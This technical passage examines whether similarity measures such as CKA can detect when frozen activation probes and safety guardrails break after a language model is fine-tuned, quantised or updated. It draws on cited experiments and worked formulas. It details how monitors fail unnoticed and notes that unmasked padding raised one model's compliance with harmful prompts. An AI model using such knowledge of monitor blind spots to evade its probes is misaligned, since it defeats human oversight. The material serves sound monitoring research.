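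The format may not explain the two increases. Shire and Kim did not separate the two effects, and in their first set, where both models received raw text, the rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases.

A team can measure the effect of the format by comparing the old model's activations on the reference prompts in both formats. Comparing the old and new models, both in the new format, then gives the effect of the weights. If the old model was not trained on chat markers, running both models on raw text is a better control. The recalibration trigger should compare the old model in its old format with the new model in its new format, because both changes will affect a frozen tool at once.

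Padding can also get into the input by accident. To process several prompts at once, software pads the shorter ones to equal length and supplies a mask that makes the model ignore the padding. If a programmer leaves out the mask in Hugging Face's transformers library, the model treats the padding as real input. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) deliberately left padding unmasked in ten chat models, with up to 128 padding tokens before each prompt. The activations shifted considerably in two Llama 2 models and two small Qwen models but changed little in the Gemma models. With 128 padding tokens, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 77.5% of harmful prompts.

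Without an attention mask to hide padding, a prompt's activations depend on the length of the other prompts in its batch, so even an unchanged model can seem to have drifted. Comparing the activations of a few prompts run singly and then in a batch will reveal the problem.

### Token positions and layers

The comparison should use the token positions that the tool reads. Shire and Kim's main probes read an average over the tokens of the whole prompt for raw text, but only those of the user's message with a chat template. Aleksandrov and colleagues use the last non-padding token.

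With a chat template, the last token is often a marker that is the same for every prompt, and a new template may replace it. Averaging activations across tokens is less sensitive to this change, but it dilutes local changes. If the activation changes at only one token in 200, the average moves by a two-hundredth of that change. Averaging over only the user's message excludes the template's tokens, but the system text can still affect the result because each token's activation also depends on the tokens before it.

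An SAE processes tokens one at a time, so each row of X should be a token. Tokens from the same prompt resemble each other, so 100 tokens from each of 50 prompts carry much less information than 5,000 independent rows would. If an update changes how the model splits text into tokens, as version 0.3 of Mistral 7B Instruct did, the rows from the old and new models may no longer match. The team can compare one vector per prompt instead.

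A single run produces the activations at every layer, so recording them all requires little beyond extra storage. Whether the recalibration trigger fires should depend on the activations at the layer the tool reads. When Aleksandrov and colleagues added padding, a shift common to all examples made up 95% of the squared movement at layer 6 and 48% at layer 18. CKA ignores such shifts, so it would miss nearly all of the movement at layer 6 and about half at layer 18.

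Damage to probes also varies between layers. In Shire and Kim's first set, the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half in 110 of 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. A team can't tell from an average over layers whether its own probe's false-positive rate has changed that much. Testing the other layers can help locate where a change begins, but testing many layers at once produces more false alarms.

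### Sample size and debiased CKA

Ordinary CKA is biased upwards, especially when there are few prompts and many activation dimensions. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so the dot product of two different prompts' activations is close to zero, while the dot product of one prompt's activations with themselves is large. Both models' tables of dot products are therefore large on the diagonal and small elsewhere, which makes the tables similar even if the activations are unrelated.

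Murphy and colleagues give an approximation for the CKA of unrelated random data. When both tables have p dimensions and n prompts, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1).

For the 1,152 dimensions of Gemma 3 1B, unrelated random activations would score about 0.92 with 100 prompts, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.10 with 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the bias should be smaller, but it still pushes the score towards 1 and can hide drift in a retrained model.

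The remedy is to leave out the diagonal. Let K̃ and L̃ be the two tables of dot products, computed without centring and with zeros on the diagonal, and let rᵢ and sᵢ be the totals of their i-th rows. The estimator, which Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, credit to earlier work by Song and colleagues, is

H(K, L) = [Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + (Σ K̃ᵢⱼ)(Σ L̃ᵢⱼ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ rᵢsᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

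The second and third terms take the place of centring. Debiased CKA is then

H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L)).

Debiased CKA can be negative, which means the data show no similarity beyond chance. Multiplying the second coordinate of the four invented points by 4 gave an ordinary CKA of 0.47 and a debiased CKA of −0.04.

A team can check the score by shuffling the rows of Y so that the prompts no longer match, which should bring it close to 0. Murphy and colleagues did this with magnetic recordings of brain activity and the activations of image classifiers. Ordinary CKA was as high for the shuffled recordings as for the matched ones, while debiased CKA showed no similarity in either case. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports debiased scores of at most 0.00054 after shuffling, with 25,000 inputs.

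Some bias still remains. Xiong and colleagues prove that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator. They also study the centred kernel distance, a related quantity that does have an unbiased estimator. If a team records every activation dimension, the square of this distance is H(K, K) + H(L, L) − 2H(K, L). The formula involves no division, so the distance also changes when the activations are uniformly scaled.

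It's better to store all the dimensions. Storing only a sample saves space, but *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that this makes debiased CKA too low on average.

The number of prompts needed depends on the data. Ciernik and colleagues found that 10,000 varied images were enough for linear CKA on a dataset the size of ImageNet, a standard image collection. A team can add prompts until the measurement stabilizes. Xiong and colleagues recommend estimating the error of their distance measure by bootstrapping (recomputing it on random resamples of the data). They warn that bootstrapping is unreliable when the true distance is close to zero, as it is likely to be between a model and a lightly fine-tuned version of it.

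### Outliers

A few prompts with unusually large activations can dominate CKA. If one activation vector, after centring, is ten times as long as the others, its dot product with itself is 100 times as large, and CKA then squares that dot product. Debiasing removes this term, but the outlier's dot products with all the other prompts' activations are still about ten times the usual size. The outlier can hide changes in the other activations if it stays in place after retraining, or make two otherwise identical sets of activations look different if it moves.

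Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, propose comparing models using only the order of distances between activations. Their triplet index is the share of prompt triplets (A, B, C) in which A is closer to the same prompt, B or C, in both models. It is about 0.5 for unrelated activations, whatever the sample size. They also prove a limit on how much outliers can change the index, which works out at 0.03 for 10 outliers among 1,000 prompts. However, the index ignores every change that CKA ignores, so it would miss the same tool failures. It is most useful for checking whether outliers account for a CKA reading, though recomputing CKA without the longest vectors is simpler.

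Dimensions with very large activations cause a similar problem. Suppose one of 1,152 uncorrelated dimensions has a standard deviation 20 times that of the others. CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, so that dimension contributes 160,000 (20⁴) while the other 1,151 together contribute 1,151. If retraining preserved that dimension and replaced the rest with unrelated values of the same spread, CKA would still be about 0.99. A dimension that is large but nearly constant has little effect on CKA because centring subtracts its mean, but it keeps the raw cosine close to 1.

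The usual remedy is to standardise each dimension in both models using the old model's mean and standard deviation. If a probe standardises its inputs, as Shire and Kim's do, the comparison then uses the same coordinates as the probe. Dimensions that hardly vary need care, since dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns noise into outliers.

### What to store when fitting a tool

A team can't reconstruct most of this after the old model has gone. When it fits a tool, it should store at least the following:

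- The reference prompts, their labels, and the exact tokens that reached the model, including the template and system text.
- The model's exact revision and configuration, with the layer, token positions and averaging rule that the tool uses.
- The activations at that layer. For 5,000 prompts and 1,152 dimensions they take up about 23 megabytes at four bytes per number.
- The tool itself, with its threshold, its standardisation statistics and its scores on the reference prompts.
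- The software versions, numerical precision, batch settings and type of processor.

If the team can't keep the activations because of privacy or limited space, it should store their means, covariances and average length. These are enough to compute the plain statistics, except the raw cosine. Every other measure would then need a working copy of the old model.

The processor belongs in the record because it can change the activations slightly. When Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral weights on two types of Nvidia processor, the activations were identical at only 1 of 17 layers. These differences were harmless to the probe, whose false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer, but a sensitive enough similarity measure would have detected them. Rerunning the old model on the new set-up shows how large a measured difference the equipment alone can produce. Shire and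 Kim also checked their fine-tuning software by running it for zero steps, which reproduced the base model's activations exactly at all 17 layers.

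## Why a small direction can break a tool while similarity stays high

CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, so retraining can wipe out a low-variance direction that a frozen probe reads and barely change CKA. Retraining can also move a high-variance direction that no tool reads, which lowers CKA while every tool keeps working.

### Deleting one direction

Take the perpendicular directions that a singular value decomposition finds in the old activations. These are the principal directions, or principal components, and their variances are λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Suppose retraining flattens direction k, so that every prompt has the same value along it, and leaves the rest alone. The expression for CKA in terms of directions then has the same λs for both models, except that the new λₖ is 0. If S stands for Σλᵢ², the numerator is S − λₖ² and the denominator is √S × √(S − λₖ²), which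 gives

CKA = √(1 − λₖ² / Σλᵢ²).

The same steps for the centred and scaled Procrustes distance give

d² = 2 − 2√(1 − λₖ / Σλᵢ).

For example, a layer might have one direction with variance 10 and 99 directions with variance 1. The squared variances sum to 199, so deleting one of the small directions leaves CKA at √(198/199), or 0.9975.

| What retraining deletes | CKA | Procrustes d² (0 to 2) | Mean canonical correlation |
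|---|---|---|---|
| One small direction | 0.9975 | 0.009 | 0.99 |
| The large direction | 0.705 | 0.094 | 0.99 |
| All 99 small directions | 0.709 | 1.39 | 0.01 |

The last column averages over the old model's 100 directions. SVCCA, as defined earlier, divides by the smaller number of directions, so it would be exactly 1 in every row if it kept every direction.

A probe that reads the deleted direction now gives every prompt the same score. Its AUROC is 0.5, and it flags nothing if its threshold was above the average score. None of the three measures changes by more than 0.01. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes other directions, so a team would have to distinguish this change from many harmless ones.

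In the two lower rows, CKA falls slightly more when the one large direction is lost than when all 99 small ones are. The Procrustes distance is about 15 times larger for the loss of the 99 small directions than for the loss of the large one, because it weights directions by variance, while CKA weights them by variance squared. Even so, the Procrustes distance barely changes when a single small direction is lost.

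Retraining may also replace the values along the direction with unrelated ones of the same spread. The probe's AUROC is again 0.5, and CKA is 1 − 1/199, or about 0.995.

### Moving every prompt by the same amount

In the four-point example, adding a constant to every activation left CKA at exactly 1. With a realistic threshold, even a small constant can sharply raise a probe's false-positive rate. Suppose a probe's benign scores follow a normal distribution and its threshold flags 1% of them, so the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average score. If retraining moves every activation by one standard deviation along the probe's direction, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new average, and the probe flags 9.2% of benign prompts. A shift of 0.27 standard deviations doubles the false-positive rate, which meets Shire and Kim's criterion for failing closed.

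A shift in the other direction is worse for safety. If harmful prompts score three standard deviations above benign ones on average, with the same spread, the probe initially catches 75% of them. If all scores then shift down by one standard deviation, it catches 37%. Its AUROC stays at 0.98, and the similarity measures that ignore translation don't change.

Measures that can detect a shift may still change only slightly. In the layer with 100 directions, a shift of one standard deviation along a small direction lowers the raw cosine by only about 0.005 if the average activation is zero. If the probe's direction is spread evenly over 100 activation dimensions, the largest mean shift in any dimension is only about a tenth of that dimension's standard deviation.

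Uniform scaling has a similar effect on a fixed threshold. If the benign scores are centred on zero and all activations grow by 20%, the frozen probe's false-positive rate rises from 1% to 2.6%, but CKA does not change. *POUR* (2025), which proposes a method for removing learned information from a model, counts this invariance as an advantage because training noise can change the size of all activations together. It also proves that mild stretching along some directions changes CKA only slightly.

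### The test on BERT

In 2021, Ding and colleagues tested whether the measures detect lost information in a real language model. They used BERT base, which has 12 layers and 768 activation dimensions, and deleted principal components from a layer's activations, starting with the smallest. At each step they measured how well a linear probe could tell positive from negative sentences in SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset.

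They also needed a standard for when a measure had registered the deletion. They took the average distance between BERT models trained from different random seeds and called a deletion detectable once it produced a larger distance than that. The last layer gave these results:

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% is chance) |
|---|---|---|
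| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

CKA changed by less than it would between two random seeds until only about 23 of the 768 components were left. A team comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version can use a much tighter threshold, since the two start from the same weights, and CKA would then cross it earlier. The percentages therefore don't apply to a recalibration trigger, and the order of the measures depends partly on how large a difference each one gives between two random seeds.

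PWCCA looks best here but did worst in a companion test, where Ding and colleagues compared layers across five pairs of BERT models trained from different seeds. PWCCA rated layer 7 of one model as further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own model. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of the other model from layers 4 and 10 of the same model. This failure matters less for a retrained model, which starts from the original model's weights. A more important weakness is that PWCCA can miss a component that shrinks. It detects a deletion because no linear map can undo one, but if retraining shrank a component to a hundredth of its size, PWCCA would not change, and a frozen guardrail that reads the component would probably flag nothing.

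The wider benchmark covers 30,480 representations. For each group, Ding and colleagues chose the most accurate representation as the reference. They ranked the others by their distance from the reference and by their gap in accuracy, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking by distance gives exactly the same order as ranking by accuracy gap.

| What varies | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
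|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and training seed, BERT | Probe, question answering (QNLI) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Layer and training seed, BERT | Probe, sentiment (SST-2) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and training seed, BERT | Probe, sentiment (SST-2) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Model, misleading word overlap (HANS) | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Both seeds, BERT | Model, antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
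| Both seeds, BERT | Model, numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Layer and training seed, image classifiers | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Layer and training seed, image classifiers | Probe, SVHN | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Training seed, image classifiers | Model, corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

Procrustes is the best measure or close to it in every row, which is why Ding and colleagues favour it. However, the margins are small outside the deletion and HANS rows, and in three rows no measure tracks accuracy closely.

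The HANS row is the closest to retraining, although it compares 100 models fine-tuned from a single pretrained BERT with one another, not with the BERT they started from. The models' accuracy on misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The average over layers does not show how sharply CKA declined. Its correlation was 0.658 at layer 7, slightly higher than the other two measures, but 0.192 at the last layer, compared with 0.465 for Procrustes and 0.574 for PWCCA. Ding and colleagues report in their appendix that resampling the models gave a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.36 for the lead of Procrustes over CKA at that layer.

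The measures rank differently in other tests. In one described by Klabunde and colleagues, researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers, and both Procrustes and CKA tracked the change in behaviour better than the CCA measures did.

### What refitted probes leave out

Ding and colleagues must have fitted a new probe after each deletion, though they don't say so outright. They drop the deleted components from the vector, so a vector that had 768 numbers has 23 after the deletion that CKA detects. A probe with 768 weights can't take that shorter vector as input.

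A new probe can use any trace of sentiment in the remaining components, while a frozen probe keeps the weights it learned with all 768 components. The frozen probe could still run if the deleted components were set to zero, but apart from sampling noise it could hardly do better than a probe fitted to the remaining ones. So a frozen probe would probably lose at least as much as the measured fall from 80% to 63%.

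The test also covers only one way for a tool to fail. Deletion removes information and leaves every other direction unchanged. In Duan's sample of failed probes, the information had mostly stayed in the layer but moved to different directions. Ding and colleagues' probes would have scored well on such a layer because they were trained fresh and would have fit the new directions. Accuracy with a fresh probe also doesn't show what happens at a fixed threshold.

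The experiment is good evidence that CKA can miss a large loss of information. It doesn't show how well any measure predicts whether frozen tools will fail in retrained models. Testing that requires measurements on frozen tools.

### Low similarity with a working tool

The deletion formula also produces false alarms. In the layer with 100 directions, deleting the large direction lowers CKA to 0.705, but a probe at right angles to it gives exactly the same scores as before.

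Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, did this kind of deletion on synthetic activations whose variances fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, this time removing the largest components first. The Procrustes column gives similarity, which is 1 for identical activations.

| Largest components removed | CKA | Debiased CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.262 | 0.389 |
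| 2 | 0.136 | 0.118 | 0.238 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.012 | 0.108 |
| 10 | 0.016 | −0.027 | 0.055 |
| 30 | 0.003 | −0.075 | 0.017 |

The formula predicts a similarity of 0.276 when the first component is lost, close to the measured 0.273. It predicts 0.971 when only the second is lost, 0.9993 when only the fifth is lost, and 0.99995 when only the tenth is lost. With variances like these, the first component determines most of the similarity score. Debiasing doesn't change this because it corrects for having too few prompts, not for how the components are weighted.

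Raju ran no probes on these synthetic activations. But each remaining component kept its values, so a frozen probe that read only components 11 and up would have worked perfectly even though CKA was only 0.016.

In a second experiment, Raju added noise only to the small components, those outside the 34 that carried 90% of the variance. CKA stayed above 0.999 for the weakest noise, fell below 0.95 as the noise grew, and approached zero once the noise was large compared with the variance originally there. So CKA detects changes in small directions if retraining makes them large, but not if they vanish or if their content changes while their size stays the same.

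Deleting a model's largest component is a drastic change, and fine-tuning may seldom do anything like it. A more plausible source of false alarms is a shift that affects only some of the prompts. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when one group of points moves a distance c in some direction while the others, a share ρ of the total, stay put. As c grows, linear CKA between the old and new points approaches

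ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² × √D.

Here m is the average of the points that stay, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the old points, and D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² is roughly the number of directions that carry much variance.

The four invented points show why this need not affect a probe. Moving the harmful prompts A and C up by 6 puts them at 7 on the second coordinate, while B and D stay at −1. The frozen probe still flags only A and C, by a wider margin than before. After centring, these are the same points as in the stretched example, so CKA is 0.47. If A and C keep moving up, CKA approaches 0.24. Training a model to refuse harmful requests more reliably might move the points this way, and CKA would then fall because the probe's task had become easier.

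Davari and colleagues found the same effect in a nine-layer network trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images and fitted a linear classifier that was right about 91% of the time. Then they moved all the activations for one class in a direction that didn't cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA quickly dropped to 0, while a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Unlike the BERT experiment, this one applies the same classifier before and after the change, as a team does with a frozen tool. However, Davari and colleagues chose the direction so that the classifier would keep working, so the result doesn't show how common such false alarms are, only that they are possible.

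Davari and colleagues also trained the network to produce chosen CKA values between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. They could push the values close to 1 or minimize them, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. In one of these networks, the values changed because part of a single class had moved away from everything else, which the training procedure had not specified. These comparisons are between layers of one network, not between an old model and a new one. The researchers also say that the awkward changes they describe may never arise in many applications.

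In a less contrived case, Raju trained image classifiers with and without a modified training procedure. On CIFAR-100, CKA between the ordinary and modified versions was about 0.77, yet average accuracy stayed between 77.0% and 78.1%. Each classifier had its own output layer, trained along with the rest of the network, but a probe moved from one classifier to the other might have failed.

### Do the directions that matter carry high variance?

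A defender of CKA can reply that a probe is unlikely to rely on a direction as small as the ones in these examples. Networks presumably devote most of their variance to what they use, so a change that breaks something important should alter high-variance directions and lower the CKA score.

The BERT results give some support for this. A probe using the largest 23 components reached 63% accuracy, 13 percentage points above chance, compared with 30 for the full layer. The smallest 55% of components, more than 400 of them, accounted for only 5 points. On average, a large component carried far more of the sentiment signal than a small one. But the top 23 left out 17 of the full layer's 30 points, and a guardrail that lost those 17 points would be of little use.

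Even a direction with above-average variance can be lost without lowering CKA much. If all 1,152 directions of a layer in Gemma 3 1B had equal variance, deleting one would leave CKA at 0.9996 because it is one of so many. In the layer with 100 directions, a direction would need about 4.6 times the variance of the ordinary ones for its complete loss to lower CKA to 0.95. With Raju's variances, only losing the largest component would lower CKA that far.

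In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. Along the way, they checked whether a decoder trained on the synthetic data could recover facts about the monkeys' task. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either colour or motion, and CKA came close to 1 while the decoder still recovered the relevant cue less accurately than it could from the real recordings. The adjusted noise captured the recordings' largest component first, and it captured the smaller ones much later under CKA than under a version of the Procrustes distance.

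On the dataset where Cloos and colleagues compared the two measures directly, a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA, but not vice versa. This evidence is limited because it comes from brain recordings rather than language models, and from noise optimised for a high score rather than a retrained network. Still, the reply holds only if the task information is confined to the top component, and in these recordings it was not.

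There is less evidence from networks that were actually retrained. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) studies networks that label every pixel of an image and then learn new classes. For two training methods meant to limit forgetting, CKA showed only a minor change in the later layers, but a test that connects parts of the old and new networks showed severe damage to their function. According to the reply, this combination should be rare.

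The variance along a direction also depends on the reference prompts. Suppose the averages for harmful and benign prompts are three standard deviations apart along one of the small directions in the 100-direction layer. In a reference set with 5 harmful prompts per 1,000, this difference adds 0.045 to the direction's variance of 1. In a set that is half harmful, it adds 2.25. Deleting the direction would leave CKA at 0.997 with the first set and 0.974 with the second. The balanced set makes the loss easier to see, though 0.974 would still reassure most people.

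A team may also build a probe for something that has little influence on most of the model's outputs, such as whether the model represents the situation as a test. Raju cites a result by Harvey and colleagues that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two representations agree on average over many possible tasks. A high CKA is therefore fair evidence about linear probes in general if the team refits them, but the team has to decide whether one particular probe still works with its existing weights.

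Before retraining, a team can test whether CKA would detect the loss of the direction w that its probe reads. The team subtracts the component along w from each stored activation, then computes CKA between the original and altered activations. The result is the CKA it would get if retraining removed only that component. If this value is 0.998, a recalibration trigger that fires below 0.99 would miss the change.

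## Probes: similarity readings set against measured failures

The formulas show that CKA can stay near 1 while a frozen probe fails, but not how often this happens when developers update real models. Finding out requires measuring both activation similarity and frozen probe performance on the same pair of models. Duan tested frozen probes in 2,520 cases but reports no similarity readings. Shire and Kim report far fewer cases but computed CKA for some of them.

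### Which updates make a probe stale

Duan trained probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, using the activation at the last token of each prompt. The probes are meant to detect harmful requests, personal information, and high-stakes situations, and to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that only sound unsafe. Duan calls the probe for this last task the refusal-compliance monitor. The high-stakes probe's prompts come from synthetic templates, so its results are a weak guide to how it would perform on real traffic.

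Five of the twelve updates are forms of quantisation. The other seven use LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Duan trained one add-on for general instruction following, one for safety and one for rewriting text without personal information, and tested each both separate from the weights and merged into them. The seventh LoRA update, QLoRA, trains a safety add-on for a quantised model.

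| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, five forms | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning does not depend on the 0.05 cut-off. With any cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, fewer than 7% of the quantised cases count as large drops, compared with more than 35% in each fine-tuned group.

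The exact percentages are less reliable because the cases are not independent. They come from two models and a few fine-tuning runs, and each probe appears five times with slightly different training samples. Separate and merged add-ons made almost exactly the same probes fail, as expected from two ways of running the same update. When Duan retrained the safety add-on with other random seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024. That is large compared with a typical drop of 0.037, so another team's fine-tune could easily give a different figure.

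The property that a probe monitors matters about as much as the update:

| Probe | AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −10 points |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −12 points |
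| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −3 points |

These shares combine quantisation and fine-tuning. Only 16 of the 768 large drops came from quantisation, so after fine-tuning alone the personal-information probe had a large drop in at least 82% of cases, and the refusal-compliance probe in at most 12%. A team can therefore tell a good deal about the risk from the kind of update and the monitored property alone, and a similarity measure is useful only if it adds to that information.

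If both probes read the same layer of the same updated model, CKA can't distinguish between them, because it gives that layer one value for a given set of prompts. Yet one probe has probably failed and the other probably hasn't. Computing CKA separately on each probe's reference prompts would give two values, but Duan's results can't show whether the value would be lower for the probe that failed.

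A team also can't tell which probe is at risk from the purpose of the fine-tuning alone. The refusal-compliance probe stayed comparatively stable after the safety fine-tunes, even though they retrained the behaviour it monitors. The personal-information probe degraded most after fine-tuning aimed at personal information, but in a smaller set of tests its AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.15 after all three updates, so the aim can't fully explain the drop. Duan suggests, without testing it, that the presence of a particular name or number may lie along low-variance directions, which fine-tuning displaces more easily than broad ones. If Duan is right, the most fragile of the four probes is also the one whose direction counts least in CKA.

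AUROC understates the loss in recall. After the update, the typical harmful-request probe's AUROC fell by only 0.024, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. Duan compares recall at the same false-positive rate before and after the update, so resetting the threshold would not undo this loss.

### Guardrails that fail with their ranking intact

Duan did not measure false-positive rates at a threshold carried over from the old model, which is the threshold a deployed guardrail uses. Shire and Kim measured them for 16 updates between public checkpoints of up to 9 billion parameters, and repeated two of the updates on a second dataset, for 18 cases in total. In each case they used only the old model to choose the probe's layer, based on AUROC on held-out prompts. They then ran the frozen guardrail, with its 1% false-positive target, on the new model.

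Only a few prompts determine the threshold, so the benign prompts were redivided 1,000 times into one group that sets it and another that tests it. The ranges in the table cover the middle 95% of the results. The prompts come from Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, two public datasets with safety labels.

| Update (dataset) | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
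| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct (Aegis) | 17.4 (10.2–32.9) | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct (Aegis) | 6.8 (4.4–11.5) | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B base to Llama 3.1 8B base (Aegis) | 3.2 (2.5–4.7) | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct (Aegis) | 1.6 (1.3–2.0) | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 (WildGuardMix) | 0.06 (0.03–0.09) | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
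| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tune (WildGuardMix) | 5.9 (4.9–7.1) | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |

The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one, the second Mistral update. Four of the ten increases are borderline, since their ranges include 2. In all ten, the guardrail also caught more harmful prompts, so the failure affected users with harmless requests. The second Mistral update halved detection of harmful prompts. AUROC doesn't show whether a probe has failed or in which of these two ways. None of the 18 probes is stale by Duan's criteria.

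Fewer updates clearly fail under a stricter comparison. Even without an update, a threshold set by about ten prompts can miss its 1% target by a wide margin on new benign prompts. Shire and Kim therefore tested whether the updated guardrail misses the target by more than the old one does. Of the seven updates tested on Aegis, only the Mistral and Gemma updates clearly increased the miss at the 1% target. At a 5% target, where more prompts determine the threshold, six of the seven did.

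They also worked out why the false-positive rate had changed. They shifted and stretched the old benign scores to match the mean and standard deviation of the new ones, then counted how many crossed the old threshold. Across 120 combinations of update, dataset and layer where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the adjusted scores reproduced the change to within that factor in 86% of cases. Shifting the scores without stretching them did so in 27%. The calculation uses the new scores, so it can explain the change only after those scores have been collected.

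AUROC barely moved, which suggests that the harmful prompts shared much of the benign prompts' shift. CKA doesn't change when all prompts shift together. It changes when the representations are stretched, but only slightly if the stretching is along a low-variance direction.

### What CKA showed on the same updates

Shire and Kim computed linear CKA for the nine cases in their first set and a tenth, the update from Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2 (both base models). They used their evaluation prompts, which are half harmful and half benign and so suited the tool. CKA never fell below 0.855 at any layer in any case.

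The paper gives the similarity reading for only two individual updates, and its supplement doesn't list the others. The table also includes the two cases in which the guardrail's false-positive rate stayed within a factor of two.

| Update | Lowest CKA at any layer | False-positive rate, new ÷ old |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct (Aegis) | 0.918 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3 8B base to Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.993 | 3.2 |
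| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | not listed | 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B, v0.1 base to v0.2 base | not listed | 1.0 |

A trigger that fires when similarity falls below 0.95 would catch the Mistral instruct update but miss the Llama one. A threshold of 0.90 would miss both, including a seventeenfold rise in false alarms. Catching the Llama update would require a threshold above 0.993. Measuring only the layer that the probe reads could require an even higher threshold, because 0.993 is the lowest reading at any layer.

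A higher cut-off might still separate the damaged cases from the undamaged ones, but only if the last two updates in the table both have a higher CKA than every damaged case, including the one at 0.993. I can't tell from the listed figures whether they do. I doubt that Qwen's does, because its update turns a base model into an instruct model, and the same kind of update lowered Mistral's CKA to 0.918. Even a cut-off that worked would be based on only two undamaged cases. Because eight of the ten cases were damaged, a team that always rechecked would be right 80% of the time without computing CKA.

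Of the two harmful updates with known CKA readings, the one with the lower reading did more harm. But the lowest reading, 0.855, came from some other case, and no case had a larger rise in false positives than the Mistral one in the table. So the update that changed the representations most by this measure did not do the most harm at the probe's layer.

The Llama result needs some caution as evidence against CKA. The update also changed how the model encodes token positions, and it did not clearly fail the stricter test at 1%, though it did at 5%. False positives roughly tripled despite an almost perfect CKA, but this does not show that the guardrail became useless. The Mistral result at 0.918 is the more serious failure because many people would find that number reassuring.

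Whether a probe counts as undamaged after retraining depends on the layer. In the update from Mistral v0.1 to v0.2, the false-positive rate didn't change at the layer Shire and Kim had chosen, but it rose by a factor of 2.9 at the worst layer.

### Why the two sets of updates give different counts

Eight of nine guardrails failed in Shire and Kim's first set, and three of nine failed in the second. Most updates in the first set turn a base model into an instruct model, while most in the second start from a model that already follows instructions. Nearly everything else in the experiment changed along with the kind of update, so Shire and Kim don't conclude that the first kind does more damage.

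| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| How they chose the updates | No written rule survives | A rule fixed before any scores existed |
| Text given to the model | Raw prompt | Chat template, except for one base model |
| Tokens averaged | Whole prompt | User's message only |
| Data | Mostly Aegis | WildGuardMix |
| Benign prompts that set the threshold | 1,000 | 5,000 |

At least one of these choices can change the result. When Shire and Kim used the last token of the template instead of the average over the user's message, three of the nine cases in the second set changed category. The update from Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had raised the false-positive rate by a factor of 2.3 with the average, but halved it with the last token. With the last token, the rate didn't double in any case in the second set. They also selected a new layer for this test, so the token position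 may not be the only cause.

Updating an already post-trained model may affect probes less than updating the base model does. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous study of OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B in which it moved a fixed threshold less. Running the second set on raw text would show whether the chat template accounts for part of the difference in their own results.

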